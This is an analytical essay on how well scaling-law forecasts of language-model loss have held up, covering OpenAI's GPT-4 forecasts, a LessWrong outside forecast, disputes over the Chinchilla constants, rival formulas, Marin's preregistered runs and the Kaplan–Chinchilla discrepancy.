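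Using logarithms also forced OpenAI to leave out some problems, because a model that never solves a problem has a measured pass rate of zero, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. OpenAI considered only combinations of problems and models in which every model solved every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. OpenAI says it registered its predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began. The models in the fit used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

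OpenAI plotted the result for the third-easiest group, which contained 23 problems, and called its predictions for that group very accurate. It said its predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, with the main exception of the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

This exception has at least two possible explanations. One is that the formula has no constant term, so it implies that pass rates approach 100 per cent on every problem as compute grows, whereas an unclear problem description could keep the real pass rate below that. The other is regression to the mean. Some problems may have been in the easiest group because the smaller models happened to be unusually good at them, and GPT-4 need not have shared that advantage. OpenAI doesn't explain the exception, and it is hard to choose between these two explanations without knowing the size of the miss.

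The excluded problems matter more than the forecast's miss. OpenAI hypothesised that its power law holds for every problem in HumanEval, but it left out the problems most likely to show otherwise. If small models never solve a problem, their results do not indicate whether a larger model will solve it sometimes, always or never. Safety teams are most interested in these cases, because they need to know when a model will first become able to do something dangerous. OpenAI explains that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. That is a good reason to exclude the problems, but the forecast still provides no evidence about them. OpenAI also does not make clear whether its condition that every model solve every included problem applied to GPT-4. If it did, any problem that GPT-4 never solved would have been removed from the comparison after GPT-4 was tested.

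Later work suggests that OpenAI's success in forecasting over a factor of 1,000 in compute could not be taken for granted. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar formula on Pythia, a family of eight public models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They measured pass rates on 128 school mathematics problems, then used the models trained with less compute to forecast the result of the one trained with the most. When each model had one attempt per problem, the forecasts became reliable only if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. But they used the logarithm of the average pass rate, added a constant term, and relied on partly trained versions of their models, so their result is a reason to want OpenAI's data rather than evidence that OpenAI was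 lucky.

### Both forecasts against the checklist

The five-item checklist for forecasts gives a mixed verdict.

| Checklist item | Loss | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | Soon after the run began, without partial results | Before the run ended, using only earlier information |
| Tolerance and variation between runs stated | No | No |
| Extrapolation factor | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
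| Alternatives named, with their forecasts | No | No |
| Every forecast reported | Unknown | Six groups described, one plotted, 15 problems left out |

The dates count in OpenAI's favour, but readers have only its word for them, because it published neither the registered predictions nor a time-stamped record of them. According to the LessWrong retrospective, OpenAI said in a video that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, about seven months before the technical report appeared, so outsiders learned of the forecasts and their outcomes at the same time. There is no particular reason to think that OpenAI misreported the order of events, but an outside record would also have shown how many formulas OpenAI had tried and whether it had made other forecasts.

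The second omission is more serious. OpenAI describes its results as having "high accuracy" or being "very accurate" without giving a numerical error, a tolerance or the variation between repeated runs. Readers can estimate the error in the loss forecast from the chart, as above, because it includes the fitted curve, but they cannot estimate the error for five of the six HumanEval groups.

OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Its charts set GPT-4's compute to 1, so the forecast supports the claim that the law held up to GPT-4's compute, but not up to any particular number of FLOP. The inference also requires that the smaller models shared GPT-4's methodology, which outsiders can't check. An independent team repeating the test would have to guess at most of the set-up.

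Finally, the forecast had only one target model. In its announcement, OpenAI described GPT-4 as the first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time. That leaves open whether the company had tried with earlier models and failed. Even if it had not, one success is weak evidence about how often the method works. The six HumanEval groups are not six independent tests, because a single fault in the GPT-4 run could have affected all of them.

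### What OpenAI wanted to find out

These criticisms apply to the forecasts as public evidence for scaling laws, but OpenAI had a narrower purpose. It wanted to check that its training system would work properly at GPT-4's scale, where extensive tuning is not feasible. It had spent two years rebuilding the system and had found and fixed some bugs in a test run, GPT-3.5.

A loss forecast is well suited to this. By the approximate formula above, a fault that wasted 90 per cent of GPT-4's compute would have raised the loss from 1.20 to 1.29, and one that wasted half would have raised it to 1.22. OpenAI's engineers had the exact figures and probably some idea of the normal variation between runs, so they may have been able to detect even the smaller fault. The forecast could therefore have been a much more severe test for them than for their readers. They didn't need an outside record or a published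 model size, and it didn't matter to them whether the same law would hold for the next model.

OpenAI claims only that "properly-trained" models follow the law, so if GPT-4's loss had been higher than forecast, OpenAI's engineers would have looked for a bug before doubting the formula. Using a forecast to check the training system means largely assuming that the law holds, so the forecast's success is a weaker test of the law.

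### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict. It gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which GPT-4 reversed a downward trend in performance. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad bet won. It was a winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which models get worse as compute grows.

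OpenAI does not report a forecast for Hindsight Neglect, so the reversal was not a failed forecast. But it does show that the success on HumanEval gives little support to claims about other tasks. The HumanEval forecast would have been just as accurate whether GPT-4 was better or worse than its predecessors at Hindsight Neglect, so on Mayo's account it did not test any claim that covers both tasks.

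The competition selected Hindsight Neglect for its unusual trend, so it is a poor guide to ordinary tasks. It is still relevant to forecasting a new capability, because a developer doesn't know in advance whether the trend will be unusual. A more serious problem is that the comparison may have mixed different training methods. OpenAI's chart labels the models by name and does not give their compute. Three older models on the chart, ada, babbage and curie, probably came from before OpenAI rebuilt its training system, since GPT-3.5 was the new system's first test run. The reversal may therefore be partly due to better methods and not only to scale. It is stronger evidence against extrapolating from whatever older models happen to be available than against a law fitted to models built in one way.

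### An outside forecast

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, a writer on LessWrong published a forecast based on public information. *Retrospective on GPT-4 Predictions* is the same writer's assessment of how it went. The forecast had three steps:

1. The writer guessed that OpenAI would use between 2,000 and 15,000 graphics processors for one to six months, which gave a central estimate of 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
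2. A scaling law that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022, known as Chinchilla, then gave a loss of about 1.87 in natural-logarithm units.
3. A straight line relating the losses of older models to their scores gave 79.4 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

OpenAI reported a score of 86.4 per cent, 7 points above the forecast of 79.4 per cent. The writer divided the 7 points by 86.4 to get an error of 8.1 per cent, and called the forecast fairly accurate. A commenter replied that it was better to compare the wrong answers. The forecast implied that GPT-4 would get 20.6 per cent of the questions wrong, about 50 per cent more than the 13.6 per cent it did get wrong. Both calculations are correct, and the commenter's is more useful when scores are near 100 per cent. The main problem is that nobody had said beforehand how the forecast would be graded.

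The writer had published every step, so readers can look for the source of the error. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the writer's figure. The Chinchilla law has an irreducible loss of 1.69, so the writer had predicted a reducible loss of 0.18. The reducible loss is proportional to C⁻⁰·¹⁵⁴, where C is compute, when developers divide compute optimally between parameters and text. Four times the compute therefore lowers the reducible loss, and with it the total loss, by about 0.035. On the writer's straight line, the score rises by about 2 points for each 0.01 drop in loss, so the corrected forecast would be about 86 per cent.

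On these figures, the wrong guess about compute explains almost all of the forecast's error. The close agreement is probably partly luck, since GPT-4's compute is an outside estimate and OpenAI may not have followed the Chinchilla rule. The straight line cannot continue much further, because it reaches 100 per cent at a loss of about 1.77 and the Chinchilla law allows losses as low as 1.69.

In the retrospective, the writer also wrongly converted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code from 1.2 bits to 1.73 natural-logarithm units, instead of 0.83, when comparing it with the predicted loss of 1.87. The comparison would not have worked even with the right conversion, because code and general text differ in how predictable they are.

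The outside forecast on LessWrong does better than OpenAI's on two items of the checklist. Anyone could read it before GPT-4's release, though GPT-4 had already finished training by then and only OpenAI knew the results. The writer also reported the forecast's failures, including a wrong prediction that GPT-4 would accept only text, along with its successes. OpenAI's forecasts were probably more accurate, but with the LessWrong forecast, readers can tell how large the error was and which assumption probably caused it.

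### What OpenAI published afterwards

OpenAI said in the GPT-4 report that it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. If OpenAI had published such predictions along with the results, they would have answered most of the complaints above.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a natural occasion for this. According to the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scaled up the text-prediction phase of training further and ran extensive safety evaluations before deployment. Those evaluations tested a finished model and were not forecasts. OpenAI's Mark Chen told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was at the next order of magnitude in the company's predictable scaling. This places the model on a trend, but outsiders cannot check the claim without a predicted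 value and a measured one.

In a 2025 talk on GPT-4.5, a speaker named two defining characteristics of GPT models: their test loss can be predicted, and lower loss brings greater intelligence, in ways the speaker called "intangible, amazing, mysterious". The quotations in *GPT 4.5* include neither a forecast of the model's loss nor the loss it reached. The speaker was confident about predicting loss, whereas OpenAI had planned in 2023 to register predictions of capabilities.

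## How far can a loss curve be extrapolated, and how have later forecasts done?

OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's loss at an extrapolation factor of about 10,000, but a developer cannot infer from one success how far to trust the next curve. A scaling law can fit every small run closely and still forecast badly, because several curves can fit runs over a limited range of compute and diverge only at higher compute.

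### Why a good fit can forecast badly

The developer with three small models measured losses of 3.50, 3.09 and 2.76, and fitted L = 2C⁻⁰·¹ + 1.5, with C in units of 10²⁰ FLOP. A different curve, L = 2.5C⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶ + 1.0, also gives the first and third losses, and misses the second by only 0.01. Ordinary variation between runs could easily be that large.

| Compute (FLOP) | Extrapolation factor | Loss if the floor is 1.5 | Loss if the floor is 1.0 | Gap |
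|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | None | 3.50 | 3.50 | 0 |
| 10²¹ | None | 3.09 | 3.10 | 0.01 |
| 10²² | None | 2.76 | 2.76 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 2.13 | 2.04 | 0.09 |
| 10²⁸ | 1,000,000 | 1.82 | 1.62 | 0.20 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Part of the gap comes from the fitted exponent. If it is wrong by 0.01, the forecast of the reducible loss is off by about 2 per cent at an extrapolation factor of 10, 6 per cent at 300 and 10 per cent at 10,000. Errors in the irreducible loss matter more at larger scales. On the first curve, the irreducible loss makes up 43 per cent of the smallest model's loss, 70 per cent of the loss at 10²⁵ FLOP and 83 per cent at 10²⁸. The forecast for a very large model therefore depends mostly on the estimate of the irreducible loss, the constant that is hardest to estimate from small models.

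Suppose the developer somehow knew the irreducible loss exactly. The logarithm of the reducible loss would then follow a straight line when plotted against x, the logarithm of compute, and the standard error of the line at a target x* would be

s × √(1/n + (x* − x̄)²/S)

where s is the scatter of the runs around the line, n is their number, x̄ is their average x, and S is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. With four runs spaced a factor of ten apart, the standard error is 0.5s in the middle of the data, 0.84s at the largest run and 2.1s at a thousand times the largest run's compute. That growth is fairly gentle. It becomes much worse when the developer has to estimate the irreducible loss from the same runs, because a change in the floor can offset a change in the exponent, as in the table.

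Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Small-Scale Experiments* how large this effect can be by fitting the same law to several independent samples of training runs. Each fit used 128 runs, with models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged beyond it, and the estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly. The models, the training text and the formula were the same each time, so the spread came from sampling error alone. A developer who fits only one curve can't directly see how much the forecast would change with a different sample of runs.

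The same researchers did extrapolate successfully over a shorter distance. After careful tuning, a law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters accurately predicted losses for one with 268 million. The larger model is eight times the size and, if the amount of training text grows in proportion, takes about 60 times the compute.

Their comparison of two network designs shows how this problem can affect a practical decision. A transformer, the usual type of language model, has normalisation layers that keep the numbers passing through it in a manageable range. These layers can go before each main block of computation (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to both designs at up to 134 million parameters. When they let each law have its own irreducible loss, post-norm's predicted loss eventually fell below pre-norm's at sizes they had not tested.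 When they gave both laws the same irreducible loss, pre-norm stayed ahead. They had earlier fitted the two smaller sizes and forecast the largest, but this did not show which way of fitting was better, because both did about equally well. They chose pre-norm because it did better at sizes near those tested and was easier to tune, and they advise against choosing a design just because it has the lowest extrapolated loss.

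Some research has to rely on the far end of the curve. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues ask how best to train when text is limited but compute is not. They judge a training recipe by the asymptote of its scaling law in parameter count, which is the loss it approaches as the model grows. This measure suits their question, but Lourie and colleagues warn that estimates of the asymptote are unreliable until the curve begins to level off, so the comparison is only as reliable as the evidence that the runs have reached that point.

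### The Chinchilla constants

DeepMind's Chinchilla law, which the LessWrong forecast of GPT-4 relied on, treats model size (N parameters) and training text (D tokens) separately:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the irreducible loss. For a fixed amount of compute, C ≈ 6ND, the loss is lowest where αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ, because moving a little compute between parameters and text no longer lowers it. If compute is always split this way, the two terms shrink together as it grows, and the reducible loss is proportional to C raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). DeepMind's values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give an exponent of about −0.154.

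In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They found that DeepMind's constants fitted the reconstructed data poorly and disagreed with the results of two other methods in DeepMind's paper.

Besiroglu and colleagues also criticised DeepMind's confidence intervals as too narrow. For the exponent that relates the best model size to compute, the interval ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. Intervals usually narrow with the square root of the number of observations, so making one ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as many runs. They calculated that DeepMind would have needed more than 600,000 runs to justify an interval this narrow, but it had probably carried out fewer than 500.

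The two sets of constants give these losses for a model that divides its compute in the best way:

| Training compute (FLOP) | DeepMind's constants | Re-estimated constants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.33 | 2.31 | 0.02 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 2.14 | 0.00 |
| 10²³ | 2.01 | 2.03 | 0.03 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.85 | 1.91 | 0.07 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.77 | 1.86 | 0.09 |

At 10²² FLOP, it makes no difference which set of constants a developer uses. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the predicted losses differ by 0.07, and a developer on the re-estimated curve would need hundreds of times more compute to reach the loss predicted with DeepMind's constants. DeepMind's interval was too narrow to reflect this much uncertainty.

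### Rival formulas and how to choose between them

Even perfect estimates of the constants would not help if the formula had the wrong shape. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) argues that researchers should judge a scaling law by its error on larger scales left out of the fit, instead of reporting the best-fitting constants.

Their main example is an image-recognition model whose error rate falls as it sees more training images. They fitted a power law plus a constant to results for up to 500 million images. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 gave largely overlapping curves on these data, and −0.24 fitted best. But −0.40 was the most accurate on results for 1 to 2 billion images, only two to four times the range of the fit.

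They compared four formulas, in which ε is the error or loss, x is the quantity being scaled up, and the exponent c is negative:

- ε = βxᶜ, a power law with no floor.
- ε = ε∞ + βxᶜ, which adds a floor, ε∞, as OpenAI's law for GPT-4 does.
- ε = β(x⁻¹ + γ)⁻ᶜ, which levels off in a different way.
- (ε − ε∞)/(ε₀ − ε)ᵅ = βxᶜ, their own proposal, in which ε₀ is the error of random guessing.

Their formula becomes the power law with a floor when α is 0. Other values of α let the curve start flat, near the level of guessing, and then fall faster before it settles into a power law. Very small models may still be in that early stage, and a formula that treats their results as part of the power law will get the exponent wrong. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that their formula extrapolated more accurately than the other three across image classification, translation and language tasks. But they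 fitted each curve to the lower half of its range and tested it on the upper half, so they extrapolated by a factor of at most 2. Such a test can rule out a bad formula, but it provides little evidence about which formula to use when extrapolating by a factor of 300 or 10,000.

Other researchers have proposed a formula that can change slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly. With one break, and compute as the variable, their formula is

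L(C) = a + bC^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The break is at compute d. The exponent is −c₀ well below the break and −(c₀ + c₁) well above it, and the constant f controls how sudden the change is. If c₁ equals −c₀, the curve goes flat after the break, like the flattened curves used earlier to judge severity.

This formula can describe a break that appears in the data, but it can't be used to predict a sudden break beyond them. If f is 0.1 and the largest run has a tenth of the compute at the break, C/d raised to the power 1/f is one ten-billionth for that run. The last factor in the formula is then almost exactly 1 for every run in the fit, so the developer could choose any c₁ without making the fit noticeably worse.

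Researchers want a unified formula for a different reason, which is to cover kinds of training that the Chinchilla law leaves out. Under the Chinchilla law, loss rises without limit as the amount of training text approaches zero, but a model that has learned nothing has a finite loss. Adding parameters also always lowers loss under the law, but a model that is very large for its training text can memorise that text and do worse on anything else. A unified formula would add a ceiling on loss, allow for this overfitting, and count compute separately from model size and data. These changes matter most to developers who are running short of text and plan to train on the same text many times. The Chinchilla law may still be adequate for developers who have plenty of text and use it once.

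Extrapolation error is a fair way to choose among these formulas, but a developer who uses held-out results to choose a formula can no longer use those results to test it. Trying four formulas on the largest model and keeping the best has the same problem as privately fitting four formulas and publishing one, so the chosen formula still needs to be tested by forecasting a new run.

### What an error in loss is worth in compute

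A percentage error in loss is easier to judge after converting it into the change in compute that would have had the same effect. If the measured loss is L, the irreducible loss is E, the exponent is −k and the error is δ, the equivalent factor in compute is

((L − E + δ)/(L − E))^(1/k)

At a loss of 2.25, an error of 0.2 per cent in the loss corresponds to about 5 per cent of the compute, using DeepMind's E = 1.69 and k = 0.154 as illustrative constants. Subtracting E from the loss leaves a reducible loss of 0.56. The error is 0.0045, which is 0.8 per cent of the reducible loss. Because reducible loss falls as compute to the power k, the equivalent change in compute is 1.008 raised to the power 1/0.154, or about 6.5, which gives 1.05.

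| Error in loss | Factor in compute at a loss of 2.25 | Factor in compute at a loss of 1.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 1% | 1.29 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 1.65 | 3.9 |

The same percentage error in loss corresponds to a larger factor of compute at a lower loss, because less of the loss is reducible. The conversion from loss to compute also becomes less reliable there. With the re-estimated constants, a 2 per cent error at a loss of 2.25 corresponds to a factor of 1.74, close to the 1.65 in the table. At a loss of 1.85, the factor is about 70 instead of 3.9, because the re-estimated irreducible loss is so close to 1.85.

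### Marin's registered forecasts

The best public record of loss forecasts comes from Marin, an open project that announces forecasts for its large runs beforehand and lets the public watch the training. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024, and its full-time engineers now work for the non-profit Open Athena.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Reported result |
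|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 25 billion | 628 billion | 10²³ | Within 0.2% of forecast |
| First large mixture-of-experts run | 129 billion, 16 billion active | 1 trillion | 10²³ | Within 1% of forecast |
| Snowball | 67 billion, 2 billion active | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | Within 1% of target |
| 535B | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Training finished on 5 November 2026 |

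A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the table gives a smaller "active" number. The compute for the 535B run comes from C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters.

Marin trained the Delphi models by one recipe at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. A registered forecast predicted the largest run's final loss to within 0.2 per cent, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's model card for one of the smaller models. The forecast extrapolated by a factor of 300, so it was fitted to runs of up to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

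The table shows how severe this test was by giving the loss under several alternatives. It uses the illustrative constants again and assumes a forecast of 2.25 for the target model. In the last three rows, the curve matches the law's height and slope at the largest run in the fit.

| What is true of the curve | Target model's loss | Difference from forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The law holds | 2.25 | 0 |
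| It flattens at a tenth of the target's compute | 2.49 | +10.6% |
| It flattens at half the target's compute | 2.31 | +2.8% |
| The irreducible loss is 1.82, not 1.69 | 2.28 | +1.4% |
| The irreducible loss is 1.50 | 2.21 | −1.7% |
| There is no irreducible loss | 2.06 | −8.6% |

An error of 0.2 per cent is much smaller than any of these differences. If repeated runs vary by no more than 0.2 per cent, Delphi's success is strong evidence against all five alternatives, including a flattening in the last doubling of compute, which OpenAI's published GPT-4 results could not rule out.

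Delphi also does well on most of the checklist for forecasts. Marin registered the forecast and published the data behind its charts, with a link to every run, so anyone can fit a rival formula and see what it would have forecast. Marin also held out models at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, with several random starting points, so readers can measure how the error grows with distance and how much loss varies by chance. The two model cards do not state how close the result had to be to count as a success, or what loss a rival formula gave.

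Marin's next large forecast was for its mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gave the registered loss as 2.252. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the final loss was within 1 per cent of that, or between about 2.23 and 2.27. With the illustrative constants, a 1 per cent error in loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in compute, compared with 1.05 for Delphi.

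Whether that is good enough depends on what the forecast is for. Hall also says that the new design has a theoretical speed-up of 6.7 times over Delphi's, or 3.6 times on the hardware Marin used. An error of a factor of 1.3 is small compared with a gain of that size, but much larger than the gain from a design change worth 10 per cent. A result within 1 per cent is also a weaker test of the curve's shape than Delphi's result. At an extrapolation factor of 300, it would only just separate the forecast from the curves with an irreducible loss of 1.82 or 1.50.

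*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Snowball also finished within 1 per cent of its loss target, and that neither it nor the 129-billion-parameter run had any sudden jumps in loss. Snowball used far more text for each active parameter, so its success extends the record to a different division of about the same compute between active parameters and text. But Marin changed the mixture of training text during the run and lengthened the passages the model could process. How much the result tests the original law depends on whether the target already allowed for those changes.

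### A forecast that is hard to fail

Marin's 535B run used about 25 times the compute of its earlier large runs, so it could have been the most informative test. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on text from many sources. The forecast relied on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena said Marin would keep improving the model during training, so the forecast would serve as "a lower bound on performance".

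This makes the test much less severe. A bound on performance fails only if the model does worse than forecast, so a result far better than the law implied would still count as a success. Improvements during the run could also hide an error in the law. If the law's forecast were 2 per cent too low and the improvements had the same effect as using 1.65 times as much compute, the final loss would match the forecast almost exactly. Dial's chart of the run shows an update to the mixture of training text, a planned second phase of the mixture and two increases in passage length. To separate the law's error from the effect of unplanned changes, Marin would need to estimate the effect of each one, for instance by also making the change in small models.

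Hall wrote in early September, a couple of weeks into the run, that it was "lining up with our predictions". That comment is useful evidence that the training system was working at the new scale, but it came too early to test the forecast of the final score.

Marin's successes show how well forecasts do for designs that people already expected to scale predictably, so they are a poor guide to how often a forecast would succeed for a new design. Dial says that a registered forecast means something only if the team launches with an architecture it trusts to scale predictably. If Marin had chosen a design far from the two earlier mixture-of-experts models, it could not have relied on the evidence of their stability, and the design would have needed a larger advantage to make up for that. Staying close to those models is sensible engineering when a team has one chance to use its hardware.

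Dial's account of the preparations shows that a small change can upset a run. In one test, the team varied a learning rate, which controls the size of the updates to the parameters. The model trained acceptably until they raised the rate by a factor of 1.2. The largest spike in the size of the computed updates then rose from about 6 times the median to about 60 times. At a factor of 1.4, it reached about 700 times. Another fault, a numerical error in a calculation spread over several processors, appeared in only about one run in ten. A curve fitted to healthy small runs would not have included the risk of either problem.

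Hall also describes an earlier Marin run, of a model with 32 billion parameters, that went badly. Marin had chosen the settings with little preparation, and the loss kept jumping until the team changed the model's design partway through. Hall mentions no forecast for this run, so it doesn't count as a missed forecast. Because the design changed, any forecast made at the start would have been for a different model from the one Marin ended up training.

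### Beyond Marin's record

Four runs by one team, using much the same method, cannot establish a general success rate. Extrapolation has also failed over much shorter distances, as in the comparison of training designs described earlier, so the extrapolation factor alone is a poor guide to a forecast's reliability. Delphi's forecast benefited from a single recipe with rules for adjusting the settings at each scale, and a developer who has neither should not expect the same 0.2 per cent error.

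A forecast of average loss can be accurate even when the losses that make up the average differ from what was forecast. If loss is 0.1 higher than forecast on one half of the test text and 0.1 lower on the other, the forecast of the average is exactly right. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) examines differences in loss between kinds of text, including regional varieties of English, using 255 models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. It separates the initial gap in loss between two kinds of text from how quickly the model improves on each. A developer who needs to know the loss on a particular kind of text should register a forecast for it as well as for the average.

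Large companies could add much more to the record. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI has published the losses of a series of its models after the text-prediction phase and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out text, and losses are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. These losses were measured on finished models, so they do not test a forecast. But OpenAI could predict its next model's loss on the same text, register the prediction before training begins, and publish the result on the same scale.

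## When a scaling law fails, what takes the blame?

The developer with three small models forecast a loss of 2.13 for the target model. Suppose the measured loss is 2.30. Something in the argument was wrong, but the result does not show what. This is Duhem's problem. If a hypothesis H and auxiliary hypotheses A₁ and A₂ together imply a result that does not occur, at least one of them is false, but we cannot deduce which from the failed prediction alone.

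The forecast of 2.13 depended on three assumptions. The scaling law had to hold at the target's compute (premise 2 of the original argument), the developer had to build the target in the same way as the small models (premise 4), and the small models had to have come close to the lowest loss possible for their size and compute. If any of these assumptions was false, the target's loss could have been 2.30.

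OpenAI does not define the "properly-trained" models its law applies to, so it could have blamed any failed prediction on the training. But if the only evidence of improper training is a loss that was too high, no result could count against the law.

Faults in the small models are harder to spot, because they change the forecast rather than the target. Lourie and colleagues work out how far an error in each small run moves a forecast when the irreducible loss is known. With four runs spaced a factor of ten apart in compute, and a target at 1,000 times the compute of the largest, an error of 1 per cent in the smallest run's reducible loss moves the forecast by about 1.1 per cent in the opposite direction. If poor tuning has raised the reducible losses by 10, 5, 2 and 0 per cent, from the smallest run to the largest, the forecast will be nearly 10 per cent too low, and even a perfectly trained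 target model will appear to have underperformed.

### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The best-documented case of this kind is a contradiction between two laws. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) both asked how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute, C, between model size and training text. Both found that the best number of parameters, N, grows as a power of compute, Cᵃ, but they disagreed about a. Since C ≈ 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens, the best D grows as C¹⁻ᵃ.

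| Study | Exponent a | Growth in model size for 100 times the compute | Growth in training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 29 times | 3.5 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.50 | 10 times | 10 times |

Developers followed Kaplan's advice in choosing the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model, Chinchilla, dividing the compute according to their own law. It did better than larger models trained with similar compute. That was good evidence for their advice, but it did not explain why Kaplan's study had given a different answer.

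Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that the learning rate was responsible. Developers usually lower the learning rate over the course of training, and Kaplan and colleagues had not matched this decrease to the amount of text each model would see. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatch raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Two teams tested the explanation in 2024. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the method behind it in steps. They did more than 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. For each compute budget, they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to those sizes.

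| Method | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the final layer | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to the text | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the settings for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

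The final layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted parameters and compute. The omitted share was about 10 per cent for the larger models in Porian's set and about 90 per cent for the smallest. This difference raises the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. Suppose the best size really grows tenfold when compute grows a hundredfold, an exponent of 0.5. If the count leaves out three-quarters of the small model and none of the large one, size appears to grow 40 times and compute 400 times, which gives an exponent of 0.62.

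Warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from a very low value. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up, about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Many small models should have finished training by then, but they had to train on extra text to get past the warm-up. This made the best amount of text look too high at small compute budgets. As budgets increased, the best amount of text therefore seemed to grow too slowly and the best model size too fast. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

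Kaplan and colleagues also used about half a million tokens for every parameter update, regardless of model size, so small models received only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues tuned the number of tokens per update and the learning rate for each model size. They got poor results with few tokens per update until they also tuned β₂, a setting that controls how much the training algorithm averages over past updates. Without tuning β₂, they might have wrongly blamed the poor results on using few tokens per update.

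Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that learning-rate decay was to blame. Their explanation was plausible, and Porian and colleagues knew of no other in the literature, but it was largely wrong. Decay changed the exponent by only about 0.03, and the final experiment, which used no decay, still came within 0.6 per cent of 0.5 on RefinedWeb.

The errors would not have shown up in the quality of the fits. In every row of the table, including the first, the power law accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the best model size. The errors were systematic, so they changed the whole trend without adding scatter.

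### A second route to the same answer

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, started from the other end. They assumed that the Chinchilla law was true and calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have found with their way of counting. Kaplan's count also omits the embedding layer, which turns each token into numbers at the start. Pearce and Song found that the total number of parameters is roughly

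N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number by Kaplan's count. By this formula, the omitted parameters are about 83 per cent of the total when N is 1 million, half when it is 10 million, and 5 per cent when it is 1 billion.

They simulated 20 models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, about the range Kaplan and colleagues had used. The simulation gave an exponent of 0.74 with DeepMind's published constants and 0.78 with the constants re-estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues. They then trained five very small models and got 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when using Kaplan's count. On this account, Kaplan's exponent is the local slope of a curve that is not a power law at small sizes, so it describes small models well but becomes inaccurate when a developer extends it to large ones.

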